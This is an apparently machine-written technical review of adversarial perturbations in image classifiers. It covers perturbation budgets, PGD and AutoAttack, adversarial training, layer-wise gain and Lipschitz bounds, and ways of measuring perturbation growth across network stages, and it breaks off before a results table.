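# How adversarial perturbations grow, shrink and hide across the stages of a model pipeline

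## Adversarial perturbations and models built in stages

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, chosen to make the model fail. Image classifiers are the best-studied case. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows a photograph that a neural network labels "whale", but labels "turtle" after a small computed pattern is added. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that random noise has little effect on average because it pushes a model's internal sums up about as often as down. An attacker can instead choose the change at every pixel so that all the pushes go the same way.

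The problem is older than modern neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates early known instances to 1988 and, for spam filters, to 2004. Two groups independently found effective attacks on neural networks in 2013.

Most models exposed to adversarial perturbations work in stages. An early stage turns the image into a list of numbers, and a later stage uses the list to assign a class. A perturbation to the image changes the predicted class only if enough of it reaches the end. Some stages enlarge the perturbation, some shrink it, and others let it through but make it hard for an attacker to compute.

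### The size of a perturbation

The model receives x + δ, where x is the input and δ is the perturbation. Two common measures of the size of δ are the L∞ and L2 norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacker's budget, ε, is the largest norm δ may have.

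An 8-bit colour image stores three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for each pixel. Researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so one level becomes 1/255. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in the image change by up to 8 levels at once. A pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128 in red, 56 to 72 in green and 192 to 208 in blue. Much smaller changes can also fool an image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by moving each value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

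Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark, sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 and the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Changing every number by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change every number by about 2.3/255, or change a single number by half its range.

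The budget has to be small so that the change is hard to see and the right answer stays the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may move every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. No classifier can recover from that. Croce and colleagues count a δ within a suitable budget as successful if the model's top class for x + δ is not the true class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead define the adversarial perturbation as the smallest δ, in the L2 norm, that changes the model's label. Their definition measures how large a change is needed to make the model fail, whereas the budget definition covers only whether a change within the budget is enough.

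### Encoder, head and stages

A pipeline in its simplest form is

answer = head(encoder(x)).

The encoder turns the input into a representation, which is a vector of numbers, and the head turns that vector into a score for each class. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. An attack that adds δ to the input x changes the representation from encoder(x) to encoder(x + δ), and it affects the head only through the difference between those two vectors.

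The encoder itself usually consists of several stages. A stage is anything that takes an input and passes on an output, such as a single layer of a network, a whole trained module, or a fixed step that resizes the image before any network runs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write many defended classifiers as f(g(x)), where f is an ordinary classifier and g is a preprocessor, such as a denoiser, whose output stays close to its input.

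A stage can also be an optimisation run. In *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers*, Shor, Fetaya and colleagues (2025) study pipelines that fit a small neural network to each image and then classify the image by the network's fitted parameters. They write the attacked pipeline as M(R(x + δ)), where x is the image, δ is the perturbation, R is the fitting procedure and M is the classifier. Their attacker can alter only the image, and the fitted parameters change only as a result of that alteration.

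One can cut a network after any layer, so the boundary between the encoder and the head is partly a choice. Measurements that are being compared should use the same cut. A stage's gain is the size of the change leaving it divided by the size of the change entering it.

### What attackers know and how they search

A white-box attacker knows the whole system. As Athalye and colleagues define it, this includes the architecture, the weights and any defence, but not the random draws that a randomised defence will make at test time. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs to the system and observe its outputs, which may be a score for every class or just the final label. Such an attacker can also build a perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as access to a published encoder but not the head behind it.

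White-box access is a strong assumption, and NIST says it is studied mainly because it represents the worst case. Real attackers can use cruder methods. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector for which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 inputs that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using optimisation.

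The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and it repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each number in the image, this tells the attacker whether raising it would raise the loss, and how steeply.
2. Move every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss. The L∞ version uses only the sign of the gradient, so all numbers move by the same amount.
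3. Project the result back into the budget: any number that has gone too far from its original value, or out of the valid pixel range, returns to the nearest permitted value.

In symbols, with step size α, loss L and true class y, the L∞ version is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels within a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10, starting from a random point inside the budget. A red value that starts at 120 and moves up every time reaches 128 after four steps and stays there. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the one-step ancestor: it takes a single step of size ε and stops.

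In a pipeline, the gradient in step 1 has to travel backwards through the head and then every stage of the encoder. If one stage supplies a derivative that is zero, random or wrong, steps 2 and 3 still run but move the image in useless directions, and the attack fails without any sign that something went wrong.

Plain PGD can also fail on ordinary networks. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) blame its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink until the computer rounds it to zero when a model is very confident. They built a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and a loss that does not depend on the overall scale of the scores. They tested both versions on the same 43 models, all trained to resist L∞ attacks. On average, 54.84% of images survived the best of their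 ordinary PGD settings with cross-entropy, and 48.53% survived PGD with both changes.

AutoAttack, from the same paper, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of the self-adjusting PGD with different losses. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search. It needs no gradients, so uninformative gradients don't protect a model against it, as *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) explains. The attacks run one after another, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tried the ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured lower robustness than the original paper reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop exceeded 10%.

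*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls AutoAttack the de facto standard for benchmarks, but repeats an older warning that a failed attack can look like real robustness when a test uses one fixed ε. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, recommend it as a minimum test. Further testing uses adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and adversarial training

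Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is strictly the share that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice researchers report the share that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack, which is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. A reported robust accuracy of 60% means that the model misclassified the other 40% either before the attack or because of it, and a better attack might raise that share.

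The most widely studied way to raise robust accuracy is adversarial training: compute perturbations during training and teach the model to give the right label anyway. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a problem with two levels,

minimise over the weights: the average of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack, which they approximate with PGD, and the outer minimum is the training.

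For training on perturbed images to protect a network against attacks, the perturbations have to be adversarial. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it on one-step attacks. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

Training a model to resist adversarial perturbations lowers its accuracy on clean images. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, it reached 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8 levels. Results have improved considerably since then, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 98 robust models on the same task with the best ordinary classifier and found that their clean accuracy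 was 12 points lower on average. The robust model with the highest AutoAttack score had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy.

That last figure needs a correction. The model is an adversarially trained network with an extra operator, MeanSparse, inserted after training. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the network without the operator scores 73.71% under AutoAttack, so the new stage seems to add about 1.5 percentage points. But an attack that replaces the gradient with an approximation lowers the modified model's score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network. The operator probably made harmful perturbations harder for AutoAttack to find and removed few or none of them.

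RobustBench tries to keep such cases rare by excluding models that have zero gradients, contain random components, or run an optimisation loop at test time. A single stage can give a whole pipeline any of these properties. The pipelines that Shor and colleagues study contain such an optimisation loop, so an AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for them than for a plain network.

### Three separate questions

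Evidence about how much a perturbation changes the representation at each stage, whether it alters the final answer, or whether an attacker can find it usually doesn't settle the other two questions, though papers on pipelines often use it that way. A perturbation may move the representation a long way in a direction that doesn't affect the head's output. It may also move the representation very little and still flip the answer, if two classes were nearly tied. And a perturbation that would flip the answer may exist within the budget even though none of the gradients the attacker computes point toward it.

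Running the clean and attacked inputs through the pipeline and comparing them at each stage gives the size of the perturbation, while comparing the two final labels shows its effect on the answer. Measuring how easily attacks can find such a perturbation is harder, because it takes several kinds of attack, including at least one that does not depend on the suspect gradients. Size measurements can also mislead if PGD has failed, because the perturbations it produced are weak, and a stage that appears to damp them might let a better-chosen one through.

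The word "obfuscation" makes the confusion worse because researchers use it for two different things. Shor and colleagues write that their fitting procedure "obfuscates the adversarial potency of perturbations", meaning that the change fades before it reaches the classifier. They also write of "gradient obfuscation", meaning that the attacker's gradients stop being a useful guide, which is close to what Athalye and colleagues meant when they introduced the term "obfuscated gradients". A single stage can cause both effects. From here on, attenuation means the fading of a change between stages, and gradient obfuscation means gradients that don't lead an attacker to harmful perturbations even though such perturbations exist.

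## How a perturbation grows from one layer to the next

A neural network layer mostly multiplies and adds, which is enough to turn thousands of changes too small to see into one large change at the output.

### One unit

A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. For an attacked input, its output is

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ,

where w is the list of weights. The perturbation shifts the output by w·δ, whatever the image shows. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker's best choice is to raise the inputs with positive weights and lower the inputs with negative ones, δ = ε · sign(w), because every term of w·δ is then positive. If the weights have an average size of m, the output rises by εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in 2014 against earlier suggestions that adversarial examples came from the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The budget caps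 the change to each input, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

Suppose a unit takes all n = 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph and every weight has a magnitude of m = 0.01. With a budget of ε = 8/255 per input, changing one input can shift the output by about 0.0003. Changing all of them can shift it by 0.96 if the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight. With random signs, the typical shift is only εm√n, or about 0.017. Matching the signs therefore makes the shift larger by a factor of √n, which is about 55 here.

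Goodfellow and colleagues tested the sign perturbation on logistic regression, a single linear unit whose output is converted to a probability. Their model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The error rate rose to 99% when the perturbation could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range.

The best perturbation depends on the norm used to limit its size. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018) gives a formula for the best perturbation of a linear function under any norm. Under an L2 budget of ε, δ should point along w, so inputs with large weights get large changes, and the output shifts by ε times the L2 norm of w. With the weights above, an L2 budget of 0.5 shifts the output by 0.28.

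### A chain of layers

Write Δₖ for the change in the vector that leaves stage k, with Δ₀ = δ. When the change entering a stage is small, the stage roughly multiplies it by its Jacobian Jₖ, the matrix whose entries tell how fast each output rises with each input. After one stage the change is about J₁δ, after two it is about J₂J₁δ, and after K stages

Δ_K ≈ J_K · … · J₂ · J₁ · δ.

Many networks alternate weight matrices with ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write the Jacobian of such a network with L weight matrices as

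J(x) = W_L · Φ_{L−1} · W_{L−1} · … · Φ₁ · W₁.

Each Φ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. Different images switch on different units, so the network's Jacobian depends on the image. If the perturbation switches no unit on or off, the approximation is exact.

The gain of stage k is ‖Δₖ‖ / ‖Δₖ₋₁‖, using L2 norms unless stated otherwise. Gains along a chain multiply, because the size of the change leaving one stage is the size entering the next. Three stages with gains of 2, 0.5 and 4 therefore make the perturbation four times as large. In *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), the single largest jump between layers often accounted for most of the measured growth.

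Gain is measured for one image and one perturbation. The largest gain of any very small perturbation at a given image is the spectral norm (the largest singular value) of the Jacobian. A Lipschitz constant bounds the gain for every pair of inputs in a stated region, which may be a small neighbourhood of one image or the whole input space.

The largest possible gain depends on the norms used to measure the perturbation and the change in output. With an L∞ budget and an L∞ measure of the output, it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of the Jacobian. This is easy to compute, since it only applies the single-unit calculation to each row. If the output is measured in L2 instead, Roth and colleagues list the problem as NP-hard. Researchers often attack in L∞ and report layer changes in L2, so they can rarely say how close an observed gain is to the worst case.

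### Why the product of layer limits is too high

If each stage k can enlarge a change by at most a factor of Lₖ, the whole chain can enlarge it by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues applied this bound to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found limits of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers, which multiply to about 793,000. By this bound alone, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.5 could change the class scores by almost 400,000.

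A perturbation is unlikely to grow that much. Szegedy and colleagues warned that a large limit does not mean adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one rules them out. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) also analyses AlexNet and gives two reasons why observed growth is below the computed limits: the direction that a layer stretches most may be one that the previous layer cannot produce, and ReLUs and max-pooling tend to bring two vectors closer together.

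Layers that act on two numbers can show the problem of direction. The layer diag(3,1) multiplies the first number by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, while diag(1,3) leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 3. Each layer has a norm of 3, so the product of the norms is 9 whether a pair uses the same layer twice or one of each.

| Layers, in order | Product of norms | Largest gain | Typical gain of a random perturbation |
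|---|---|---|---|
| diag(3,1), then diag(3,1) | 9 | 9 | 6.4 |
| diag(3,1), a 45° rotation, then diag(3,1) | 9 | 6.95 | 5 |
| diag(3,1), then diag(1,3) | 9 | 3 | 3 |

If both layers are diag(3,1), the perturbation (1,0) becomes (3,0) and then (9,0). If the second layer is diag(1,3) instead, (1,0) becomes (3,0) and stays there, because the second layer stretches only the second coordinate. Similarly, (0,1) is unchanged by the first layer and becomes (0,3) after the second. No perturbation grows by more than a factor of three. The product of the layers' norms equals the largest possible growth only if the output direction that each layer has stretched most is exactly the direction that the next layer stretches most. In AlexNet, which has eight layers, this can fail at any of the seven places where one layer feeds the next.

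When someone uses the product of the layers' norms to guarantee robustness, any excess over the true growth makes the guaranteed safe distance too small. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) multiplies the norms of all layers but the last by the length of the difference between two classes' weights in the last layer. The result limits how fast one class's lead over the other can shrink as the input changes. If the lead is 2 and the limit is 9, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.22 can reverse the order of the two classes. If the true limit were 3, the safe distance would be 0.67, and the calculation would have guaranteed only a third of it.

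### Random noise and chosen perturbations

The last column of the table is a root-mean-square average over all directions. For a matrix with n inputs and singular values σ₁ to σₙ, which are its stretch factors along n perpendicular directions, that average is

√((σ₁² + … + σₙ²) / n).

The difference in the table is modest because a random perturbation in two dimensions is never far from the best one. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the difference can be much larger. If a chain with 3,072 inputs multiplies perturbations along one direction by nine and leaves all other directions unchanged, a random perturbation typically grows by only 1.3%. If every direction had the same gain, as in the bottom row of the table, the attacker couldn't increase the growth by choosing a direction.

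Szegedy and colleagues saw this difference in a small network for handwritten digits. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network misclassify every training image. Random noise about five times as large, at 0.3 per pixel, made it misclassify 5% of them.

To test whether attacks use the high-gain directions, Roth and colleagues computed the singular directions of a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network at test images and compared them with the perturbations that an iterative gradient attack had found. The perturbations lined up strongly with the directions of largest gain, and progressively less with directions of lower gain. How much the gain is concentrated in a few directions may depend on how the network stores what it has learned. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues report in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial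 Robustness* that networks whose structure makes them easy to compress can develop a few highly sensitive directions.

### ReLU, pooling, normalisation and residual connections

A ReLU on its own never enlarges a change. If its input moves by 0.5, its output moves by 0.5 when the unit stays on, by nothing when it stays off, and by something in between when the input crosses zero. A unit whose input is well below zero stays off under a small perturbation, which lowers the gain near a given image. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) computes upper bounds on this gain that hold only within a stated distance of one image. On AlexNet and two smaller networks, these bounds were well below the usual norm-based ones for small perturbations and rose as the permitted distance grew.

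A ReLU can also undo a cancellation between two layers. Suppose one layer copies a number into two units and the next subtracts the second unit from the first. Without ReLUs, a change in the number has no effect on the result. With ReLUs, if a bias keeps the second unit off while the first stays on, the whole change reaches the result. Multiplying the weight matrices together first and taking the norm of the result can therefore underestimate the real gain in a network with ReLUs, even though it corrects the loose product to 3 for the bottom row of the table.

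Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window. Szegedy and colleagues count it among the stages that cannot enlarge a change, which is true if the windows don't overlap. If they do, a value that is the largest in two windows appears twice in the output, and a change to it has a gain of √2.

Normalisation can raise or lower the gain. At test time, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each channel, divides by a stored standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale, so the channel's gain is the scale divided by the standard deviation. For example, a channel that varied little during training might have a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a gain of 10 if the scale is 1. Batch normalisation also makes the weight norms of neighbouring layers hard to interpret. Doubling the weights just before it doubles the stored standard deviation once the statistics are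 updated, so the combined gain of the two stages stays the same.

Other kinds of normalisation divide by a quantity computed from the current input. Szegedy and colleagues analyse one that divides a vector x by (c + ‖x‖²)^γ, where c is a small constant, and find that its gain cannot exceed c^(−γ), which is 10 for c = 0.01 and γ = 0.5. The gain approaches this limit only when x is close to zero. For a vector of length 10 it is at most about 0.1, so the stage amplifies changes to weak signals and damps changes to strong ones.

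A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes h + F(h) instead of F(h). The incoming change passes through in full, and the branch F adds its own response. If the branch has a gain of at most r, with r below 1, the block's gain lies between 1 − r and 1 + r. For r = 0.5, ten blocks could enlarge a change by a factor of 58 or shrink it to a thousandth of its size. The largest growth occurs only if the branch responds in exactly the same direction as the incoming change in every block, and the largest shrinkage only if it responds in exactly the opposite direction in every block. If the branch responds at right angles with its full gain of 0.5, the change grows by a factor of about 1.12 per block and about 3 over all ten.

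### How far the linear picture reaches

The product of Jacobians at x describes the effect of very small perturbations, and an attack within a normal budget may be too large for it. For ReLU networks, the exact change in the output is the average Jacobian along the straight line from x to x + δ, multiplied by δ. The accuracy of the product at x therefore depends on how much the Jacobian varies along that line.

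Goodfellow and colleagues supposed that a network's Jacobian varies little around an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by finding every point along a line where a network switches from one linear piece to another. The line from an image towards its fast-gradient-sign version crossed many pieces, significantly more than a line in a random direction. Roth and colleagues also found that the largest singular value of an ordinarily trained network's Jacobian becomes large as one moves away from a test image. A Jacobian computed at the clean image can therefore underestimate how much an attack will grow.

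These results count against the claim that an image and its adversarial version share one linear piece. They count less against the argument that many small changes add up, because that argument still applies within each piece. One-step attacks also often work, even though they use only the gradient at the clean image.

### Adversarial training as a limit on the gain

If attacks exploit the directions of largest gain, training against attacks should shrink those gains. Roth and colleagues proved a version of this. They start from the power method, which finds the direction that a matrix J stretches most by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J, multiplying the result by J's transpose (J with its rows and columns swapped), and rescaling. For diag(9,1), starting from (1,1) gives a vector with components in the ratio 81 to 1 after one round and 6,561 to 1 after two. A gradient attack does much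 the same thing when it runs the image forward through the network and then sends a gradient backward, because the backward pass multiplies by the transpose of the Jacobian.

Under the conditions of their theorem, adversarial training is equivalent to

minimise over the weights: the average of [ L(x, y) + λ · ‖J(x)‖ ],

where L is the loss, ‖J(x)‖ is the largest gain at the training image x, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises it. The input norm is the one that defines the attacker's budget. The conditions are strict. The budget must be so small that no perturbation within it switches any ReLU. The attacker's step size must go to infinity, so that each step forgets the last one. And the attacker must maximise the distance between the clean and the attacked class scores, whereas standard attacks usually maximise the cross-entropy loss for the true label.

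Ordinary adversarial training meets none of these conditions exactly, so much of the evidence comes from experiments. Roth and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways: normally, adversarially, with a penalty on the largest gain at each training image, and with a penalty on the norms of the weight matrices. They set the penalties so that the regularised networks matched the adversarially trained one on clean test images. Adversarial training and the penalty on the gain both lowered the singular values markedly and produced equally robust networks. The penalty on the weight matrices barely changed the singular values and added little robustness. The tests used ten-step gradient attacks, with checks at more steps, so the absolute levels of robustness may be too high, but weak attacks are less likely to explain the difference between the two penalties.

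That contrast is relevant to the product of layer norms because the weight penalty acts on those norms. A good classifier has to change its answer sharply somewhere between the classes, in regions with few or no images. A limit on the gain over the whole input space has to allow for those regions. The gain can be much lower at actual images, where robustness is measured.

The same view explains why training on one-step attacks protects poorly against iterative ones. One step amounts to one round of the power method. If the two largest gains are 3 and 2.9, one round starting from (1,1) gives components in a ratio of only 9 to 8.41, so the network trains against a direction still far from the worst one.

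### Feature compression

In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, later presented at ICLR 2026, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that fragility comes from feature compression rather than from a large gain in some direction, the explanation used so far. They object to explanations based on the gap between a network's tolerance of random perturbations and its tolerance of chosen ones, because even an ideal classifier has that gap. In their main example, the ideal classifier withstands random perturbations √d times larger than the smallest chosen perturbation that fools it, where d is the number of input dimensions, and the neural network has a gap of the same order. But the network tolerates far smaller perturbations of both kinds than the ideal classifier does.

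The example has d data points. Each point is a list of d independent Gaussian random numbers and has its own class. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest data point withstands any perturbation shorter than half that distance, which is about 39 for d = 3,072.

If a linear network outputs 1 for a point's own class and 0 for every other class, its output for class i must be zero at the other d − 1 points. In d dimensions only one direction is perpendicular to all of those points, so the output depends only on the input's component along that direction. The data point is about 55 long, but this component is typically around 1. An attacker needs only to cancel it and add a similar amount in favour of another class. The required perturbation stays below a constant however large d becomes, so the network's robustness is of order 1/√d of the best possible.

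In this example, a change of length 1 along the sensitive direction shifts the class output by roughly 1, which is an unremarkable gain. But replacing the data point with one from another class, a change of length 78, shifts that output by only 1. The network is fragile because it responds weakly to the real difference between the classes. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression and measure it by the angle θ between the network's gradient and the line joining the two classes. If the gradient has a similar size everywhere, the attacker's path is about cos θ times as long as that line.

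The result extends to deeper linear networks and to a two-class problem with 2^d data points. The dimension result is weaker for nonlinear networks. It holds close to a single point and assumes that the gradients and the difference between the classes are independent Gaussian vectors. Such vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so this comes close to assuming the compression that the theory is supposed to explain. Whether training produces such gradients is an empirical question.

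In small artificial problems, the predictions were close to the measurements. Of 20 linear networks that learned a 12-dimensional task perfectly, 18 had converged to the direction that the theory assumes. For those 18, the theory predicted an average robustness of 0.33 of the best possible, and the measured figure was 0.36. For nonlinear networks with 17 inputs, the theory predicted that the attack would need perturbations of 0.153 and 0.150 times half the distance between the classes on two sets of inputs, and the measured values were 0.155 and 0.146.

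The tests on images are more limited. For all five handwritten 7s that an attack turned into 1s, the angle at the clean image predicted too small a perturbation. A calculation along the whole path between the two images came close for four of them. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Gao and colleagues paired four pictures of English springers with the nearest pictures of Afghan hounds. The predicted perturbations were 3% to 8% of half the distance between the paired pictures, while the attack needed 6% to 8%. For one pair, the prediction was less than half of what the attack needed.

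Half the pixel distance between two photographs is also a poor substitute for the smallest change that would make a person see the other breed, and nobody has an ideal classifier for dogs. The network is fragile relative to that distance, but the distance may overstate how robust an ideal classifier would be. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the theory still needs to be extended to more general data, architectures and training. A short version of the work from 2026 has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, which fits the evidence better.

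### When growth is guaranteed

A Lipschitz constant gives an upper bound on how much a perturbation can grow, but it doesn't show whether the perturbation will grow at all. Guaranteeing growth requires a lower bound on the gain, which is harder to get. Any linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs maps some nonzero perturbations to zero, so no positive lower bound can hold there for every perturbation. A theorem that guarantees amplification therefore has to restrict the layers, the perturbations or both.

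*Detecting Adversarial Data via Provable Adversarial Noise Amplification*, published by Mumcu and Yilmaz in May 2026, proves a theorem that gives sufficient conditions for a network to amplify adversarial changes across its layers. Earlier work had used the uneven growth of these changes without formally justifying it. A network that fails the conditions may still amplify adversarial changes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Growth that other researchers measure in ordinary networks therefore can't be treated as an instance of the theorem without checking that those networks meet its conditions. Mumcu and Yilmaz also propose a special architecture and a training loss based on the layers' spectra, both meant to strengthen the amplification so that a detector can pick it up.

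## Measuring growth layer by layer

Where no theorem guarantees growth, one has to run the model and measure. The measurement needs two passes through the pipeline, one with the clean input x and one with x + δ:

1. Record zₖ, the vector of activations leaving each stage k, in both passes.
2. Subtract one from the other: Δₖ = zₖ(x + δ) − zₖ(x).
3. Take the norm ‖Δₖ‖.
4. Compare it with the norm at the stage before.

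The two passes must differ only in their input, so batch normalisation has to use its stored statistics and any random stage has to use the same draws both times. Running the clean input twice is a quick check, because every Δₖ should then be zero.

Measuring the change only at the input can be misleading. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) trained a denoiser to restore the pixels of attacked ImageNet photographs. Under attacks with a budget of 16 levels, the average distance to the clean image fell from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 14.4% to 13.8%. Layer measurements showed that this was because the small remaining change grew through the network until, at the top, it was close to the change caused by the original attack. A second denoiser, trained to restore the class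 scores instead, left the images further from the clean pixels than the attack had, yet accuracy rose to 69.2%. These attacks were not designed to get past the denoisers, so an adaptive attack might do much better.

### Four measures of a change

The absolute difference is ‖Δₖ‖ itself, or the average size of its entries, which is what Shor and colleagues plot. It depends on the stage's width and the scale of its numbers.

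The relative difference is the size of the change divided by the size of the clean activations, ‖Δₖ‖ / ‖zₖ(x)‖. Liao and colleagues used it with the L1 norm, the sum of absolute values. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, average it over a batch of inputs and call the result a Layer Vulnerability Score. They take a high score to mean that the layer amplifies perturbations. But the score includes growth from earlier layers, so a layer that shrinks a large incoming change can still score high.

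The gain, ‖Δₖ‖ / ‖Δₖ₋₁‖, isolates what one stage does.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues use a ratio that corrects for width. They divide the squared norm by the number of entries Dₖ, which gives the mean squared change per entry, and compare neighbouring stages:

dₖ = ‖Δₖ‖² / Dₖ

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001).

The constant avoids division by values close to zero. When it is negligible, Aₖ equals the squared gain multiplied by Dₖ / Dₖ₊₁, so an Aₖ of 16 means that the typical change per number grew fourfold. The constant has a larger effect when d₀ is small. If every pixel changes by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, d₀ is about 0.001 and the constant lowers the first ratio by about 9%. If d₀ is 0.0001, the constant halves the ratio.

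Neither the gain nor Aₖ is right for every purpose. A layer that outputs four copies of each number has a gain of 2, even though it only duplicates the change, and an Aₖ of 1. If a layer keeps one number out of sixteen, and that number is the only one that changed, its gain is 1 but its Aₖ is 16.

### A worked example

Suppose a network has four inputs and three layers of different widths. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the numbers in a layer are equal and change by the same amount. The last column leaves out the constant 0.0001.

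| Stage | Width | Each number, clean → attacked | Absolute difference (L2) | Relative difference | Gain | Aₖ from the stage before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 | 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.2 | 20% | | |
| Layer 1 | 16 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 0.8 | 10% | 4 | 4 |
| Layer 2 | 4 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 1.2 | 60% | 1.5 | 9 |
| Layer 3 | 9 | 2.0 → 2.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 1.25 | 0.69 |

The order of the three layers depends on the measure, so a claim that "the perturbation grows most in layer 2" means little unless it names the measure. Layer 3 has the largest absolute difference and layer 1 the largest gain. Layer 2 has the largest relative difference and the largest Aₖ, but the order of layers 1 and 3 differs between those two measures. Whether a layer enlarges the change at all can also depend on the measure. Layer 3 has a gain above 1 but an Aₖ below 1, because it spreads a slightly larger change over more than twice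 as many numbers.

This happens in real networks too. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, compared clean and attacked activations in five image classifiers. They measured the Euclidean distance divided by the number of entries, and the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The Euclidean measure stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final layer. The cosine distance grew or fluctuated in the convolutional layers, then mostly disappeared at the end in four of the five networks.

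Part of that jump may come from the way they normalised the distance. If every one of n numbers moves by 0.1, the Euclidean distance is 0.1√n. Their description implies that they divided this by n, which gives 0.1/√n, a smaller value for wider layers. A layer of 100,000 numbers would get 0.0003 and a layer of 200 would get 0.007, about 22 times as much, even though each number moved by the same amount. Dividing by √n instead would remove this effect.

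### A few large shifts

Networks respond to harmless changes too, so even a sound measure needs a baseline. Yun and colleagues built one from random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. For each pair of neighbouring stages, they pooled the values of Aₖ under all three changes and set a bound at the mean plus three standard deviations. They then counted how often at least one Aₖ exceeded its bound.

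The experiments covered 12 combinations of dataset and network, using four networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 have residual connections, while VGG-11 and VGG-13 are plain chains of layers. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the gap between class scores. All four attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255.

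On average, at least one transition exceeded its bound for 3.57% of harmlessly changed inputs and 87.51% of attacked ones. The largest Aₖ made up 70.17% of the sum of all Aₖ values for an attacked input. Each pair of figures in the table below lists the shallower network first.

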